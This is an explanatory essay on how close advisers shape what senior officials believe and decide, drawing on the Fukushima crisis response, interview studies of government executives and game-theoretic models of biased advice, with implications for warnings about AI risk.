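# How close advisers shape what senior officials believe and prioritise, and what this means for warnings about AI risk

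## Why senior officials depend on a few trusted people

Presidents, ministers and the heads of large public bodies decide many questions that they have neither the training nor the time to study. They get most of what they know about these questions from advisers, usually a handful whom they trust personally. Political scientists have studied this dependence mostly in foreign policy, and historians have studied it in cases where scientists tried to warn a government. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a researcher who thinks an AI system could do great harm must usually rely on someone else to explain why to the person with the power to act.

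On the evening of 12 March 2011, Naoto Kan, then Prime Minister of Japan, asked whether cooling a reactor at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant with seawater might set off the nuclear chain reaction again. A tsunami had knocked out the plant's power the day before, and the building around the reactor had exploded that afternoon. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, answered that he could not rule it out. The people in the room took about two more hours to agree to the seawater. Workers had already started pumping it at around 19:04, according to the timeline of TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. At around 19:25, TEPCO's liaison in Kan's building told the company that the Prime Minister's office had not yet approved.

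Kan believed that he knew more about nuclear technology than the ministers around him, but he had no way to check Madarame's answer. He also had little faith in the officials whose job was to help him. *III. Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the final report by the Japanese cabinet's committee on the accident, describes several exchanges with officials. On the first afternoon, Kan asked the head of the nuclear regulator, who could not tell him, where the plant's emergency diesel generators were. Ministers found the officials silent or hard to follow and came to distrust them strongly. By the end of the month, Kan had appointed his own special advisers from outside the government, most of them from universities.

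### The people and their posts

A senior official is a president, minister or head of a large public body who has the authority to decide. A confidant is someone whose judgement the official personally trusts, whether or not they hold a government post. The inner circle is the few confidants the official consults repeatedly before deciding.

Kan's inner circle formed within hours. He found the crisis centre under his office too noisy and crowded to think in, so he moved to a room on the mezzanine, where he worked with two senior ministers, a deputy cabinet secretary and a special adviser, Goshi Hosono. Madarame and a TEPCO executive joined them to answer questions. Senior civil servants from all the relevant ministries stayed in the crisis centre. After the small group moved up to the fifth floor, those civil servants could hardly find out what it was discussing, according to the same committee's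 *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011).

Formal rank is a poor guide to who belongs to a leader's inner circle. When Vice President Hubert Humphrey argued against escalating the war in Vietnam in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson responded by excluding him from the discussions. A group that excludes dissenters in this way may come to value agreement over accuracy, a failing that the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink.

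A gatekeeper is an adviser who controls which people, papers and questions reach the official. On the night of 14 March, TEPCO's president telephoned Kan's ministers about evacuating staff from the plant. The ministers discussed it until about three in the morning before Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, took the matter to Kan. Edano was acting as a gatekeeper, which was a legitimate role because someone has to decide what is worth a prime minister's attention at that hour.

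A chief of staff is a gatekeeper almost by definition, because they run the official's diary and office. Donald Trump gave the post to Stephen Miller on 6 November 2026, as the White House announced in *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026). Miller's predecessor, Susie Wiles, lost the post days after the Republicans lost control of Congress, according to LAist's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026). Replacing a chief of staff can change who gets to see a president without any change in law or policy.

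The American national security adviser coordinates foreign and defence policy from inside the White House and does not need the Senate's approval, so a president can pick someone he trusts. McGeorge Bundy held the post under John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, and Henry Kissinger held it under Richard Nixon. In Britain, a special adviser is a political appointee who works for a minister and, unlike a civil servant, need not be impartial. People in Westminster follow these appointments closely. When Andy Burnham's new government formed in September 2026, *Who's Who In Andy Burnham's No 10?* (Rodgers, 2026) covered the Labour figures joining the Prime Minister's staff, and the Institute for Government's *Five tips for Labour's new special advisers* offered advice on getting things done.

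Science advisers, by contrast, are usually appointed for their expertise and may or may not gain the official's personal trust later. A friend outside government already has that trust and may or may not get a post. Edward House was one of Woodrow Wilson's closest advisers for years, and for most of that time he held no government post.

Sometimes a senior official has no trusted adviser on a subject. *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (EconoTimes, October 2026) relayed a Guardian report that Prime Minister Burnham wanted an AI adviser to fill a gap in his policy unit. According to the report, the adviser would prepare for AI's effects on employment and counsel him on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time.

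### Deep uncertainty

Officials depend less on particular advisers when a technical question involves ordinary risk, which experts can estimate from good records. Suppose a minister must decide how high to build a sea wall on a coast where people have measured the tides for a century. Engineers can fit a standard statistical model to the measurements and find, say, that a surge above a certain height has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one such surge in thirty years is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. The minister may not be able to do this calculation, but a second engineer with the same records would get a similar answer, so it matters little which engineer the minister asks.

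Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. This definition follows *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* from RAND, an American research institute that develops methods for such decisions. The chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe in the next few decades is an example. Experts disagree about how the harm would come about, and therefore about how likely it is. Even if they agreed on both, they would still disagree about how much benefit a government should give up to avoid it. *Deep Uncertainty*, a paper from the field of decision analysis, describes cases where experts' probabilities for an event span the whole range from 0 to 1, or where experts cannot agree on which events to consider. The paper's point is that even when assigning a probability is possible in principle, it may not be possible before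 somebody has to act.

Officials depend more on trusted people when a warning concerns an event that has never happened. Anyone can compare a flood forecaster's past forecasts with the water level, but nobody has a comparable record for an unprecedented event, so an official deciding whether to believe the warning ends up judging the person who gives it. A second opinion does not settle much, because two honest and competent experts may start from different models, and an official who chooses between them is in effect choosing a model, probably without noticing. Short deadlines increase the dependence by ruling out slow remedies, such as commissioning a review or waiting for more data.

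Kan's problem with the seawater was only partly of this kind. Physicists agree on how chain reactions work, but the people in his room did not know the state of the reactor, and none of them could explain the physics in a way that convinced him. So an official can depend just as much on advisers when specialists regard the question as settled. Better specialists would have helped Kan, whereas under deep uncertainty, consulting more specialists may only produce a wider range of answers.

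When experts disagree, some officials use that as an excuse to ignore them all and follow a hunch. But American presidents do ask for help, at least in foreign policy. In a sample of records of presidential meetings between 1947 and 1988, about a third of the presidents' contributions were requests for information or advice.

### What advisers supply

When officials deliberate, their advisers supply information, define the problem, and recommend what to do. Supplying information mostly means leaving things out. By the mid-1960s American ambassadors were cabling home about 400,000 words a day, and no president could read more than a small fraction of that. Even basic facts about what has happened can be hard to establish. In August 1964 President Johnson and his advisers spent hours trying to find out whether North Vietnam had attacked an American destroyer a second time.

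A problem definition is an account of what kind of situation an official faces, and it determines which facts and options seem relevant. When fighting broke out in Korea in 1950, an adviser could describe the same events as a civil war, which made outside intervention look like meddling, or as communist aggression, which made staying out look like surrender. The same thing can happen with AI. An adviser who presents a new model as a move in a contest with China will draw attention to how fast American companies can build, while one who presents it as a product that might fail dangerously will draw attention to testing.

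Much of a decision is settled before advisers debate a list of options, because the way the problem was defined has already excluded all the others. The advisers' recommendations come last but get most of the attention. Historians can say, for example, which of Kennedy's advisers favoured diplomacy, air strikes or a blockade in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

In practice the three functions overlap. Madarame's answer to Kan was formally information, but he said only that he could not rule the danger out. He gave no rough probability and did not compare the danger with that of leaving the reactor uncooled, so his listeners had to guess whether he was advising them to wait.

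Officials also keep people close for reasons that have little to do with advice. Familiar people are a comfort under strain. A respected general or professor gives political cover, because the official can point out that they agreed. Officials keep some people close because they would do more damage as outsiders, by leaking or by resigning with a public letter. Regular access to an official is therefore weak evidence of influence.

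### Belief, attention and decision

An adviser can influence an official in at least three ways, by changing what the official believes, pays attention to, or decides. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways advisers affect international crises, which roughly match these. Counsel mainly changes beliefs, control of the agenda changes what gets attention, and political pressure can change a decision without changing the official's beliefs.

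The evacuation around Fukushima shows how advisers affect what officials pay attention to. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where the wind would carry radioactive material. The earthquake had broken the links that carried data on how much the plant was releasing, but the system could still estimate the direction of spread. The government drew its evacuation zones solely on the information and views of the people assembled on the fifth floor, and the investigation committee found no evidence that anyone from the ministry responsible for SPEEDI was among them. The forecasts never came up for discussion. The committee added that the zones might have been the same even if they had, because the release data were missing.

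What officials believed mattered more on the night of the telephone calls. TEPCO's president told ministers that he might have to evacuate the plant, without making clear that the workers controlling the reactors would stay. The ministers thought he meant everyone, and when Edano told Kan this, Kan refused at once. About an hour later the president told Kan that the company had no such plan, but by then Kan had decided that the government needed a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's offices, and he got one that day. He acted partly on a misunderstanding, according to the committee, but information flowed better afterwards.

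Decisions are the hardest of the three to attribute. Kan's group sometimes had technical advice telephoned to the plant, but in most cases the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had already reached the same conclusion. The plant's actions therefore mostly matched the advice, even though the advice had very little influence on them. The advice did make a difference on the few occasions when it conflicted with what Yoshida and his head office wanted, because they then tended to give way.

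### Where the evidence comes from

Archives are the best source on what people said to one another before a decision. Their main weakness is that governments tend to keep them closed for decades. They also miss informal conversations outside meetings, where no one takes notes. Interviews are available sooner and can cover those conversations, but people misremember and have reputations to protect. Experiments avoid both problems. A researcher can give similar people the same imaginary decision, vary only the advice, and measure what changes. But the participants seldom hold high office, and their answers have no real consequences.

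Official inquiries can call for documents and question nearly everyone involved. The Fukushima committee had interviewed 456 people by mid-December 2011, but it wrote in *VI. Wrap-up and Recommendations* that time constraints and high radiation had left some causes unexplained. It also had to correct a basic error in its interim report, which had placed Kan's first-night discussions on the fifth floor when they had mostly taken place on the mezzanine. The final report's text includes Toshiso Kosako of the University of Tokyo among five outside advisers Kan appointed, but a footnote lists five names without his. Inquiries also happen only after a disaster or at least a scandal.

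Press accounts come first and are the least reliable, mainly because readers cannot tell what an unnamed source stands to gain. Two weeks after the tsunami, The Japan Times (2011) reported that "government sources" blamed Kan's helicopter trip to the plant for delays in the early response. In May, the press reported that Kan had ordered TEPCO to stop pumping seawater on 12 March. The Japan Times' *Kan denies he pulled plug on seawater* (2011) recorded his denial and TEPCO's statement that the pumping had stopped for 55 minutes. In fact, the pumping never stopped. When Yoshida heard that the Prime Minister's office had not yet approved it, he quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore the order he was about to give, then loudly ordered a halt so that head office would hear. Most of what people outside government know about how advisers have shaped AI policy since 2023 comes from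 this kind of reporting and from interviews.

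## Whom officials consult and how they choose experts

The best-known accounts of inner circles come from foreign-policy crises, in which a president meets the same few appointees day after day. Janis based his idea of groupthink on such cases. Most senior officials never handle such a crisis, and researchers have seldom asked them whom they consult in their ordinary work. For *Tell It Like It Is*, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues (2014) asked this of twenty people who ran organisations just below cabinet level in the US federal government under President Obama, none of them in foreign policy. The interviews lasted more than three hours on average.

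Kelman and colleagues compared ten executives who had a reputation for doing the job unusually well with ten picked at random from an official list of senior posts. For the most part, the two groups took advice in the same way. To choose the outstanding executives, the researchers asked for nominations from about 750 specialists in American government and from sixteen people with a view of the whole government, in places such as the White House budget office or a congressional committee. Only 38 of the specialists replied, but all sixteen of the others did, and each of the ten executives chosen had several nominations.

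### A team of seven and many other sources

The executives had something like an inner circle, a group they normally met to discuss important topics and make decisions. The outstanding executives described groups of seven people on average, and the randomly chosen executives described groups of 6.6. Research on groups suggests that five or six people is about right for making decisions, because a smaller group lacks variety and a larger one lets people leave the work to others.

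The executives also got information from well outside the team. On average they named 5.2 categories of source, such as "direct reports" or "trade press", with each category counted once however many people or magazines it included. Subordinates of every kind made up only 27 per cent of the sources. Ten executives named a superior, usually the deputy secretary of their department, and nine named people at their own level elsewhere in the department. Six named outside advisers or friends, and five named academics or other outside experts.

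Even among subordinates, the executives looked mostly outside their own front office. Fourteen cited direct reports, meaning people who run a unit such as a bureau or the legal department, and only seven cited personal staff such as a chief of staff. Bureau heads have their own sources of information and are usually more senior than personal staff, so they are better placed to disagree with the executive. Where the executive was a political appointee, 78 per cent of the direct reports were career civil servants. But only 39 per cent had been in place when the executive arrived, so many executives could have chosen the people around them.

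All this is hard to reconcile with the closed circle that Janis described. An executive who also listens to a superior, a rival bureau and the trade press has several chances to find out that the team is wrong. Nineteen of the twenty could describe a time when they had changed their mind before making a decision, most often because of new information. In an earlier paper from the same interviews, *Complexity and Courage in US Federal Executive Decisionmaking*, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues (2013) reported that seven executives said whom they consulted depended on the question. The researchers had expected to hear a lot about friends from before the executives' time in government, but only one person mentioned asking them for advice.

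### What the executives may have left out

These are the executives' own accounts, and nobody watched them make a decision. Few people would tell an interviewer that they listen only to their friends. Kelman and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking for examples instead of general claims. That probably helped, but almost anyone can give one example of listening to a critic, even if they rarely do.

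Leaders may also overestimate how much disagreement they hear. One executive was pleased that nobody at a meeting had objected to a proposal and took this as support. A colleague explained that "around here, if people disagree with you, they don't say anything." The outstanding executives were more doubtful than the others that civil servants gave them their frank views.

The researchers counted each source once, however often an executive used it, which also makes the circle look wider. A chief of staff she talks to ten times a day counts the same as a trade magazine she reads once a month. Kelman and colleagues acknowledge that the shares would look different if they had been able to measure time. The 27 per cent figure also depends on including newspapers, websites and books. If only people are counted, the 2013 paper's figures give subordinates 28 of 67 mentions, or about 42 per cent.

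People consulted early may also have less influence than those who speak last. One executive described ending a discussion by turning to "my most trusted folks", telling them which way the decision was going and asking whether they saw anything missing. Another recalled advice from Colin Powell, the general who became Secretary of State, to start forming a decision with 30 per cent of the information and to make it at 70 per cent. An expert who arrives after that point is too late, however open the executive was at the start. Seven of the ten executives with a reputation for success stressed being decisive, compared with one of the others, so they may be especially likely to work this way.

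The interviews provide little evidence about decisions under deep uncertainty. The researchers asked each executive about the hardest decision they had made in the job, expecting to hear about complicated ones. Most, including all ten outstanding executives, instead described decisions in which they knew what they thought was right and needed the courage to do it. The 2013 paper suggests that for such decisions, an adviser who offers moral support may be more useful than one who brings more conflicting information. These executives also had superiors and often had to publish their reasons. A president in a crisis has neither constraint, so his circle may well be narrower.

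### Finding an expert

When officials need a specialist they do not know, they mostly ask people they do know. For *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012) interviewed 32 people involved in Australian public health policy and reported on 26 of them: eighteen civil servants, four current or former ministers or state premiers, and four ministerial advisers. Influential researchers had named the interviewees as policymakers they had seen using research, so the group probably took more interest in experts than officials usually do.

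More than four-fifths of the civil servants said they would look for a new researcher mainly through their contacts, starting with colleagues in their own department and in other governments. Researchers the department already trusted would then recommend others, which one civil servant compared to pyramid selling. Civil servants also looked at who had sat on earlier committees, and one said she could put together a new committee this way within a few days. Nobody described a formal procedure. Two branches put research out to open tender, but civil servants there often encouraged people they had already worked with to apply. Some interviewees complained that the same researchers sat on everything, and that each state had its favourites, who tended to be local.

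Ministers and their advisers found experts by asking staff and colleagues, and six of the eight also used media coverage. One adviser had "absolutely no idea" how to find an expert who was not already prominent in the media. A researcher who approached a minister's office without an introduction was unlikely to get a meeting. Two advisers said they avoided such meetings, one because there would be no way to tell whether to trust the advice. If the researcher did get a meeting, civil servants or advisers would brief the minister beforehand on the researcher's credibility.

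One civil servant thought that no researcher could push a large policy through just by knowing the right people, because too many parts of government had to agree to it. Sometimes officials did not think of researchers at all. When a minister asked for a group on a contentious social issue, the adviser who set it up did not consider including a researcher, although there was plenty of relevant research.

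### Competent, honest and on our side

Nearly all the interviewees said that a researcher had to be trustworthy. Haynes and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations of trustworthiness into competence, integrity and benevolence, categories they took from earlier research on trust.

When judging competence, interviewees looked beyond a good academic record to whether an expert understood how government works, would settle for a practical answer and could speak for a whole field as well as their own studies. Politicians liked titles and famous universities, partly because the prestige helped them defend policies in public. Civil servants often needed a particular piece of work done behind the scenes, so they cared more about whether a researcher had previously delivered good work on time.

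Everyone agreed that integrity requires a researcher's advice to match the research. Most of the politicians also worried about motives. They had met researchers who exaggerated the importance of a disease to get funding to study it, and one minister said that you don't go back to those people. Only a quarter of the civil servants shared this concern. One did not mind if a researcher enjoyed the limelight, as long as what they said was right.

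Benevolence in this sense meant being committed enough to the government's policy to put up with compromises, or at least not to attack them in public. Once the government had settled on a direction, interviewees seldom worked with researchers who were not "on our side", and they kept likely troublemakers out of confidential discussions. All of them also said they wanted independent advice, which is in tension with these practices. An official who chooses experts this way will probably hear more disagreement about the details of a policy than about whether to have it.

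Half the politicians and a third of the civil servants criticised researchers who "came out with guns blazing", especially those who made wild predictions. Anyone who warns of an unprecedented catastrophe, such as one caused by AI, risks giving that impression, even if their reasoning is careful.

### Who supplies the information

Officials may also unintentionally give misleading answers about where they get their information. For *Identifying public health policymakers' sources of information*, Oliver, de Vocht and colleagues surveyed people involved in public health policy in Greater Manchester in 2010. They approached 152 people, nearly all of them senior, and got 68 usable replies. Respondents ticked sources on a list, then named the people and organisations that gave them information. The researchers mapped the named people as a network and counted how many respondents had named each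 person.

The ticks and job titles suggested that officials turned to the people one would expect. "Experts in the area" and government websites got the most ticks, at 36 each. The job title mentioned most often was Director of Public Health, the person who leads local public health work, with 17 mentions. Professors got eight.

However, the person with the most nominations (fourteen) was a mid-level manager in a local public health network who had no training in public health. The second most nominated person, with eight, worked for an organisation that analysed local data for councils and the National Health Service (NHS). A few respondents named academics, but no academic was central to the network of nominations.

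Part of the difference arises because Greater Manchester had ten Directors of Public Health. Even a popular job title did not make any one of them stand out, and they may have felt they ought to name one another. But the manager also had a real advantage because his job covered both the NHS and the local councils, so people on each side could ask him what the other needed. Many of the public health professionals got nominations only from colleagues within the NHS.

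The network may include people whose information the respondents ignored. The survey also left out most of the junior people whom respondents named, so nobody knows where those people got their information. Some of it may have come from academics, whose work would then have reached the respondents indirectly. Still, a researcher who wanted to reach these officials might have done better to brief the manager than to write to all ten directors.

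Oliver, Innvær and colleagues reviewed 145 studies from around the world and concluded, in *Negative stereotypes about the policymaking process hinder productive action toward evidence-based policy* (2014), that policymakers often prefer to get information from friends and colleagues rather than from papers and journals. They thought that in Britain this tends to favour academics at Oxford, Cambridge and three London universities, because policymakers may know them from their student days. They also thought that chance played a large part, such as who happened to be available that day.

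### Science advice today

Many people who work in science advice are unhappy with how governments use it. Nature (2024) sent a survey to about 6,000 people, most of them on the mailing list of an international network for government science advice, and almost 400 answered. Eighty per cent of respondents called their country's system poor or patchy, and 78 per cent agreed that science advisers lack influence in government. These figures are probably too negative, because dissatisfied people have more reason to answer and people who supply advice tend to think that governments should take more of it.

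Mobolaji Odubanjo, who runs the Nigerian Academy of Science, told Nature that policymakers in Africa depend more on personal relationships than those in richer countries do. As he put it, "I call my friend who I trust to ask him what to do." Judging by the Australian interviews, officials in richer countries do much the same, though they may have more trusted contacts to choose from.

Britain has one of the world's most elaborate systems of science advice, but personal contacts still matter a great deal there. McAlary, Grama and Sigdel (2026), in *Government and academia*, interviewed more than thirty officials, academics and intermediaries about how the central civil service deals with researchers. Every department now has a chief scientific adviser, though some have little clout, and all the major departments have published lists of questions on which they want research. Universities have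 also set up dozens of units to help their academics reach policymakers. But many of these schemes developed separately, and busy officials often do not know which one to use. They warn that officials tend to end up consulting senior researchers from well-established institutions, who are easier to reach and have had time to build contacts in government.

Officials who had to advise ministers at short notice told the Institute for Government that they often had little choice but to sideline evidence. According to the institute's later study of expert networks, in its *Government and academia* series, officials like using established contacts because they can get a quick answer without a slow procurement process. Officials can also be franker with these contacts about what they do not know, particularly if the academic already has security clearance. But the same people get heard repeatedly,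 and the contacts are easily lost when an official changes jobs, which happens often.

A department can introduce its officials to more experts at fairly low cost. Since 2020 a small team at the Ministry of Justice has built a network of more than 400 academics, and by 2025 it had held 43 online seminars to introduce their research to officials. More than 100 people attended each month. An official who has heard a researcher speak at a seminar knows someone new to consult, although the Institute for Government does not report how often officials follow up.

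Formal advisory bodies can disappear as easily as personal contacts. The Institute for Government recorded that Britain's AI Council, a group of outside experts set up in 2019, stopped meeting in 2023, when the department responsible for technology moved to more ad hoc advice. Ad hoc advice can bring in new people quickly, but it makes the choice of experts depend more on whom officials happen to know.

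A change of government can replace many of the groups ministers consult at once. An analysis in PoliticsHome drew on records of more than 160,000 meetings that British ministers held up to 2026. Of the ten groups that met ministers most often before Labour took office in 2024, only the Local Government Association was still in the top ten afterwards. Groups representing employers and farmers dropped out, and trade unions came in. Unlike the interviews, these records do not depend on what officials choose to tell a researcher, but they cover only formal meetings.

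Officials thus hear from more people than popular accounts of closed circles of cronies suggest, and whom they hear from varies more from one decision to the next. But outsiders still get a hearing mostly because someone the official already trusts knows them.

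## Why an official may rationally trust a biased adviser

The Australian officials whom Haynes and colleagues interviewed wanted advice that was independent but came from people on their side. Economists and political scientists have built models in which wanting both can make sense. In these models, a biased adviser is one who would want something different done even if he and the official agreed on all the facts, so he need not be dishonest or mistaken. An official who knows which way an adviser leans may do well to follow him, and may sometimes learn more from him than from someone neutral.

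### How much a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an adviser can tell someone who knows that he is biased. Suppose a health minister is deciding how much to spend on preparing for an epidemic. Its severity is a number between 0 and 1, and before hearing any advice she considers every value equally likely. She wants spending, measured on the same scale, to match the severity. Her adviser knows the severity, but he is more cautious than she is and wants spending to exceed it by a fixed amount, b. Each of them suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between actual spending and the spending they wanted. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and she cannot check what he says. Game theorists call this cheap talk.

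Suppose the adviser's bias, b, is 0.05. If the minister took his numbers at face value, he would add 0.05 to each. She knows this, so she would subtract 0.05, which would lead him to add 0.10, and so on. She therefore cannot rely on exact numbers from him.

Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can still credibly say which of a few bands the severity falls in. With b at 0.05, there can be three bands, with cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467. The minister spends the midpoint of the band he names, which is 0.067 for "low", 0.30 for "medium" and 0.733 for "high". He has no reason to lie, because a lie would move her spending too far. For example, if the severity is 0.10, he would like her to spend 0.15. If he truthfully says "low", she spends 0.083 less than he wants, but if he says "medium", she spends 0.15 more than he wants.

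At each cut-off, the adviser is indifferent between two messages. At a severity of 0.133, for example, he wants spending of 0.183, which is exactly halfway between the 0.067 and 0.30 that the two messages would produce. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT that this condition makes each band 4b wider than the one below it. With N bands, the extra widths add up to 2N(N−1)b, which must be less than 1 because the bands have to fit between 0 and 1. When b is 0.05, the extra widths total 0.6 for three bands and 1.2 for four, so four bands do not fit.

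| Adviser's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Minister's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (he conveys nothing) | 0.083 |

An adviser who wants nearly the same thing as the official can give more detailed advice because he is tempted only by small exaggerations. Even if the bands he reports are narrow, any lie would move the official further than he wants. An adviser with a large bias would welcome a large exaggeration, so only very wide bands keep him honest. If his bias is large enough, the range of possible answers has no room for two such bands.

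The bands are narrowest where the adviser speaks against his inclination. When this cautious man says there is little to worry about, the minister learns the severity to within 0.133, but when he says the severity is high, she learns only that it is above 0.467. An adviser with a reputation for alarm has the same difficulty, since he can give precise reassurance but only vague warnings.

The adviser also gains nothing from his bias. The minister allows for it, so average spending is the same as if he had none, and the lost detail hurts them both. She would do better to let him decide. Spending would then always be 0.05 higher than she wants, which gives a squared error of 0.0025 instead of 0.016. That is a good argument for deferring to a mildly biased expert, but she has to commit to it in advance, because once she saw the amount he had chosen, she would want to cut it by 0.05.

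Advisers can convey more when there are several things to compare. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. Nobody would believe him if he said both were excellent, but he can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. A general who always wants more money can still give useful advice about which of two weapons programmes is better, as long as he does not mind which one gets the money. If he has even a slight favourite, his ranking may reflect that instead.

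This also depends on what the official expects. If she has already decided that the adviser's words are uninformative, he has no reason to choose them carefully, and they become uninformative as a result.

### When a sceptic says "act"

Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) considers a simpler situation, in which an official must choose between two options using imperfect advice. For example, an official may think there is a 10 per cent chance that a reported danger is real, and be willing to act only if that chance rises above 50 per cent. She can consult a habitual sceptic, who says "act" in 40 per cent of dangerous cases and 2 per cent of safe ones, or a neutral adviser, who says it in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of safe ones.

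In 1,000 such cases, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The sceptic says "act" in 40 of the dangerous cases and 18 of the safe ones, so the danger is real in 40 of the 58 cases where he says it, or 69 per cent. The neutral adviser says it in 80 dangerous cases and 180 safe ones, so his "act" raises her estimate of the chance of danger only to 31 per cent. She would act on the sceptic's word but never on the neutral adviser's alone. The neutral adviser is no less perceptive, but he needs less evidence before he says "act", so his warning is weaker evidence of danger.

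Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser, such as a hawk who urges restraint, alerts a leader to the harm a policy could do. Myers thought this especially important to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

Calvert also concluded that a rational official should sometimes seek out sources that lean her own way, a practice called selective exposure that psychologists usually regard as a failing. An official who is already inclined not to act could be persuaded by a fellow sceptic who recommends action, but not by someone who recommends it every week. A president surrounded by people who agree with him might therefore be using his time sensibly, provided they would tell him when they changed their minds.

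The example depends heavily on the 50 per cent threshold, which makes sense only if missing a real danger is no worse than acting needlessly. The sceptic misses 60 of the 100 dangers, while the neutral adviser misses 20. On these figures, the official does better with the neutral adviser once a missed danger is more than about four times as bad as a needless precaution. If it is more than nine times as bad, she should act if she has no advice, so she needs an adviser whose all-clear she can believe. The sceptic's all-clear lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to only 6.4 per cent, while the neutral adviser's lowers it to 2.7 per cent. The case for relying on sceptics is therefore weakest for possible catastrophes, where a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.

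The official also has to know which way the adviser leans. Listeners who agree that advice is more credible when it goes against the adviser's bias can still disagree about what that bias is. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, some think he is speaking against his commercial interest and take the warning more seriously for that reason. Others think he is advertising the power of his product or seeking regulations that smaller rivals could not afford.

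### Seven advisers who think alike

Most officials consult more than one person. The American executives in Kelman and colleagues' interviews usually met with a team of about seven. A team's advice is more useful when its members don't all make the same mistakes.

Suppose that n advisers are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two advisers' errors is r, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging n/(1+(n−1)r) independent ones. Seven advisers whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 7/(1+6×0.6), or about 1.5, independent advisers. If each is typically wrong by ten percentage points, averaging seven independent advisers would reduce the typical error to 3.8 points, but averaging these seven reduces it only to 8.1. Hiring more people like them barely helps, because even an unlimited number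 would be equivalent to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent advisers. Three advisers whose errors correlate at only 0.1 do better, being equivalent to 2.5.

Advisers' errors correlate when they trained together, read the same briefings or got their jobs through one another. The Australian civil servants found new experts by asking the ones they already trusted, which is quick but probably makes the experts' errors more correlated. The official can also cause the correlation, because advisers who have all learned what the official likes to hear will make the same mistakes even if they have never met. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) finds that when a policymaker has a strong bias, the information others provide takes on that bias.

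An official who overlooks the correlation between her advisers' opinions will be too confident. If two of Calvert's neutral advisers independently say "act", the chance that the danger is real rises from 10 to 64 per cent, and the official should act. If one of them got his opinion from the other, it rises only to 31 per cent. She may not be able to tell which situation she is in.

Adding advisers can also make each one less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models an official and advisers who each have only a rough indication of the truth. If the official has one adviser, he will report his indication honestly as long as his bias is at most 1/8. If she adds a second, equally informed adviser, the limit falls to 1/10, so an adviser with a bias of 0.11 would start to lie. Crawford and Sobel's adviser stayed honest because a lie could move the official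 further than he wanted. When she listens to several people, each report moves her less, so a lie is less likely to overshoot.

Playing advisers off against one another can work, but only under demanding conditions. If two advisers both know the exact answer, the official can threaten to do something they would both hate whenever their reports differ, so each tells the truth to avoid contradicting the other. Real advisers often know different things. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl found that when advisers each hold a separate piece of the information and communicate through cheap talk, a single official learns nothing from them, but several officials listening together can learn everything. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies other settings in which an extra adviser, or better outside information, leaves the decision-maker worse off because the advisers then reveal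 less.

### Loyalty and competence

Leaders often have to choose between a loyal aide who knows little and an expert who wants something different. According to Migrow and colleagues, the best choice can change twice as the expert's aims move away from the leader's. While their aims are close, she should consult both advisers. When the gap is wide enough that the expert would lie with the aide present but not in private, she should send the aide away. She should replace the expert with the aide only when the expert would lie even in private. Honest advice reduces the leader's error considerably in their model, where her average squared error is 1/18 on her own, 1/24 with one honest adviser and 1/30 with two, if both know as much as she does.

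The loyal aide's weakness may be that he knows the same things as the leader. Migrow and colleagues also show that his advice becomes less valuable the more his information overlaps with hers. An old friend who shares her background and reads what she reads may have nothing to add, even if he is completely trustworthy.

They match their results to real appointments, with mixed success. Barack Obama's decision to keep George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, looks like a preference for competence over agreement. Their account of Boris Johnson's choice of Dominic Cummings as chief adviser in 2019 is less convincing. They describe Cummings as a loyalist with no earlier policy experience, but he had spent years advising Michael Gove, including at the Department for Education. Since the model allows for consulting both advisers, either one or neither, almost any appointment will fit one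 of its outcomes.

*Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) describes a tension between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect from them. Dictators have a further reason to prefer mediocre advisers, because a capable one is better placed to overthrow them.

### Choosing hawks and doves

Leaders want more from an appointee than good advice. *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024) models a president who is choosing, say, a defence secretary and knows that a foreign rival and the voters are watching. The secretary can be a hawk, who is too willing to use force, or a dove, who is too reluctant, and can be either loyal or independent enough to resign publicly if the president ignores him.

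A president may have good reason to follow a hawkish adviser even when she disagrees with him. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting and conceding are equally likely to be right in a crisis, and that her own judgement is correct 70 per cent of the time. Her adviser knows the right answer, but there is a 30 per cent chance that he is the kind of hawk who would recommend fighting regardless. She thinks she should concede, and he tells her to fight. By Bayes' rule, the chance that fighting is right is 59 per cent, so she should follow his advice. If her own judgement were correct 90 per cent of the time, the chance would be only 27 per cent, and she should overrule him. Malis predicts that experienced leaders will appoint fewer biased advisers, because they have less reason to follow them. If a known hawk recommends conceding, even an inexperienced leader can be sure the advice is sincere.

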